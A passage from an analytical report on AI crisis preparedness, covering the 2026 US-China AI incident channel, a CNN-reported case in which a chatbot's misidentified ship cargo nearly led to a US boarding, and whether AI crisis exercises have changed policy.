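In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which refers to "SI incidents", and the Chinese text, which refers to "AI incidents". President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. It would still help to confirm this before an official has to decide whether a faulty chatbot is a reason to use the channel.

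This is close to what Robot Insurgency players wanted, and on paper it narrows the last gap more than any law narrows the others. But the two governments agreed only to establish a channel. The announcements do not define what counts as an incident, who answers or what either side promises to reveal. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. Chatham House research cited in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives their argument some support. It found that governments built their response networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19, not beforehand.

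### The Chinese ship

Before the channel existed, an AI error nearly caused a confrontation with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the US military.

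*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

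The claim that this "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. CNN spoke to four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle writes that the episode could have led to human extinction, but this would have required China to respond to a boarding with force and both sides to escalate to nuclear war. The articles by Schuler and Biddle both rely on CNN's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. The accounts support the narrower conclusion that an AI error got as far as a military operation before anyone checked it.

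The officials' difficulties partly matched those of the FlowGPT players. Both groups lacked a reliable routine for judging what an AI had produced, and CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies. But the players worried about how dangerous a powerful model was, while the officials needed to know whether an ordinary chatbot was wrong about a cargo.

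The officials also faced a different version of the attribution problem. Robot Insurgency players knew that an attack had happened and asked who was behind it. In the real case there may have been nothing to attribute, which officials learned by tracing the report to its source. They also moved too quickly, whereas the FlowGPT players lost time debating whether they had a crisis.

A channel for AI incidents would probably not have helped, because nobody knew the problem was an AI incident until they had checked the intelligence. The Americans could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but that might have revealed what they had intercepted. Players in Cyber Surprise also had to choose between warning someone and protecting a source.

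Players in RAND's exercises may not know who attacked them, but they can trust the briefing's account of what happened. An organiser could easily remove that assurance by including one false, AI-written report in the usual format, then see whether anyone asks where it came from.

### Whether an exercise has changed a policy

As of early December 2026, no published account showed that an exercise on an AI crisis had changed a government's plan, rule or budget. CISA's playbook is the closest case, but the agency announced it before the exercises ended.

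In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, organised an exercise in which US agencies considered how an AI arms race with China might unfold, from trade wars to real wars and possibly AGI. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* quotes an article that describes the exercise and then Sullivan's decision to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The quoted passage attributes the decision to his view of AI as a source of geopolitical advantage, and says that he was extending a Cold War policy. It does not say that the exercise led to the decision, and he might well have restricted the chips without it.

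The channel to Beijing also suggests, but doesn't prove, that RAND's sessions influenced policy. Players asked for a channel in 2025, and the two governments announced one in 2026. But the idea is obvious to countries that already know about nuclear hotlines, and no public account links the negotiators to the sessions. Establishing a link would require evidence that the negotiators attended a session or used its report.

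The effects of the July break-in are much easier to see. Within about five weeks, it led to a hearing in California and a request from OpenAI for a stricter law. The FlowGPT officials expected something like this, and discussed using their simulated crisis to win attention and money for lasting preparations, which would have been harder to get in a quiet year. Exercises might therefore matter mostly because they give officials a proposal to use when a real incident comes.

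The 1905 wargame that led to new British mobilisation plans had a quicker effect, partly because sceptics could check its shipping times. AI exercises have produced few findings that people can check in this way. An organiser could produce one by timing how long it takes an official to reach a developer's on-call engineer at night.
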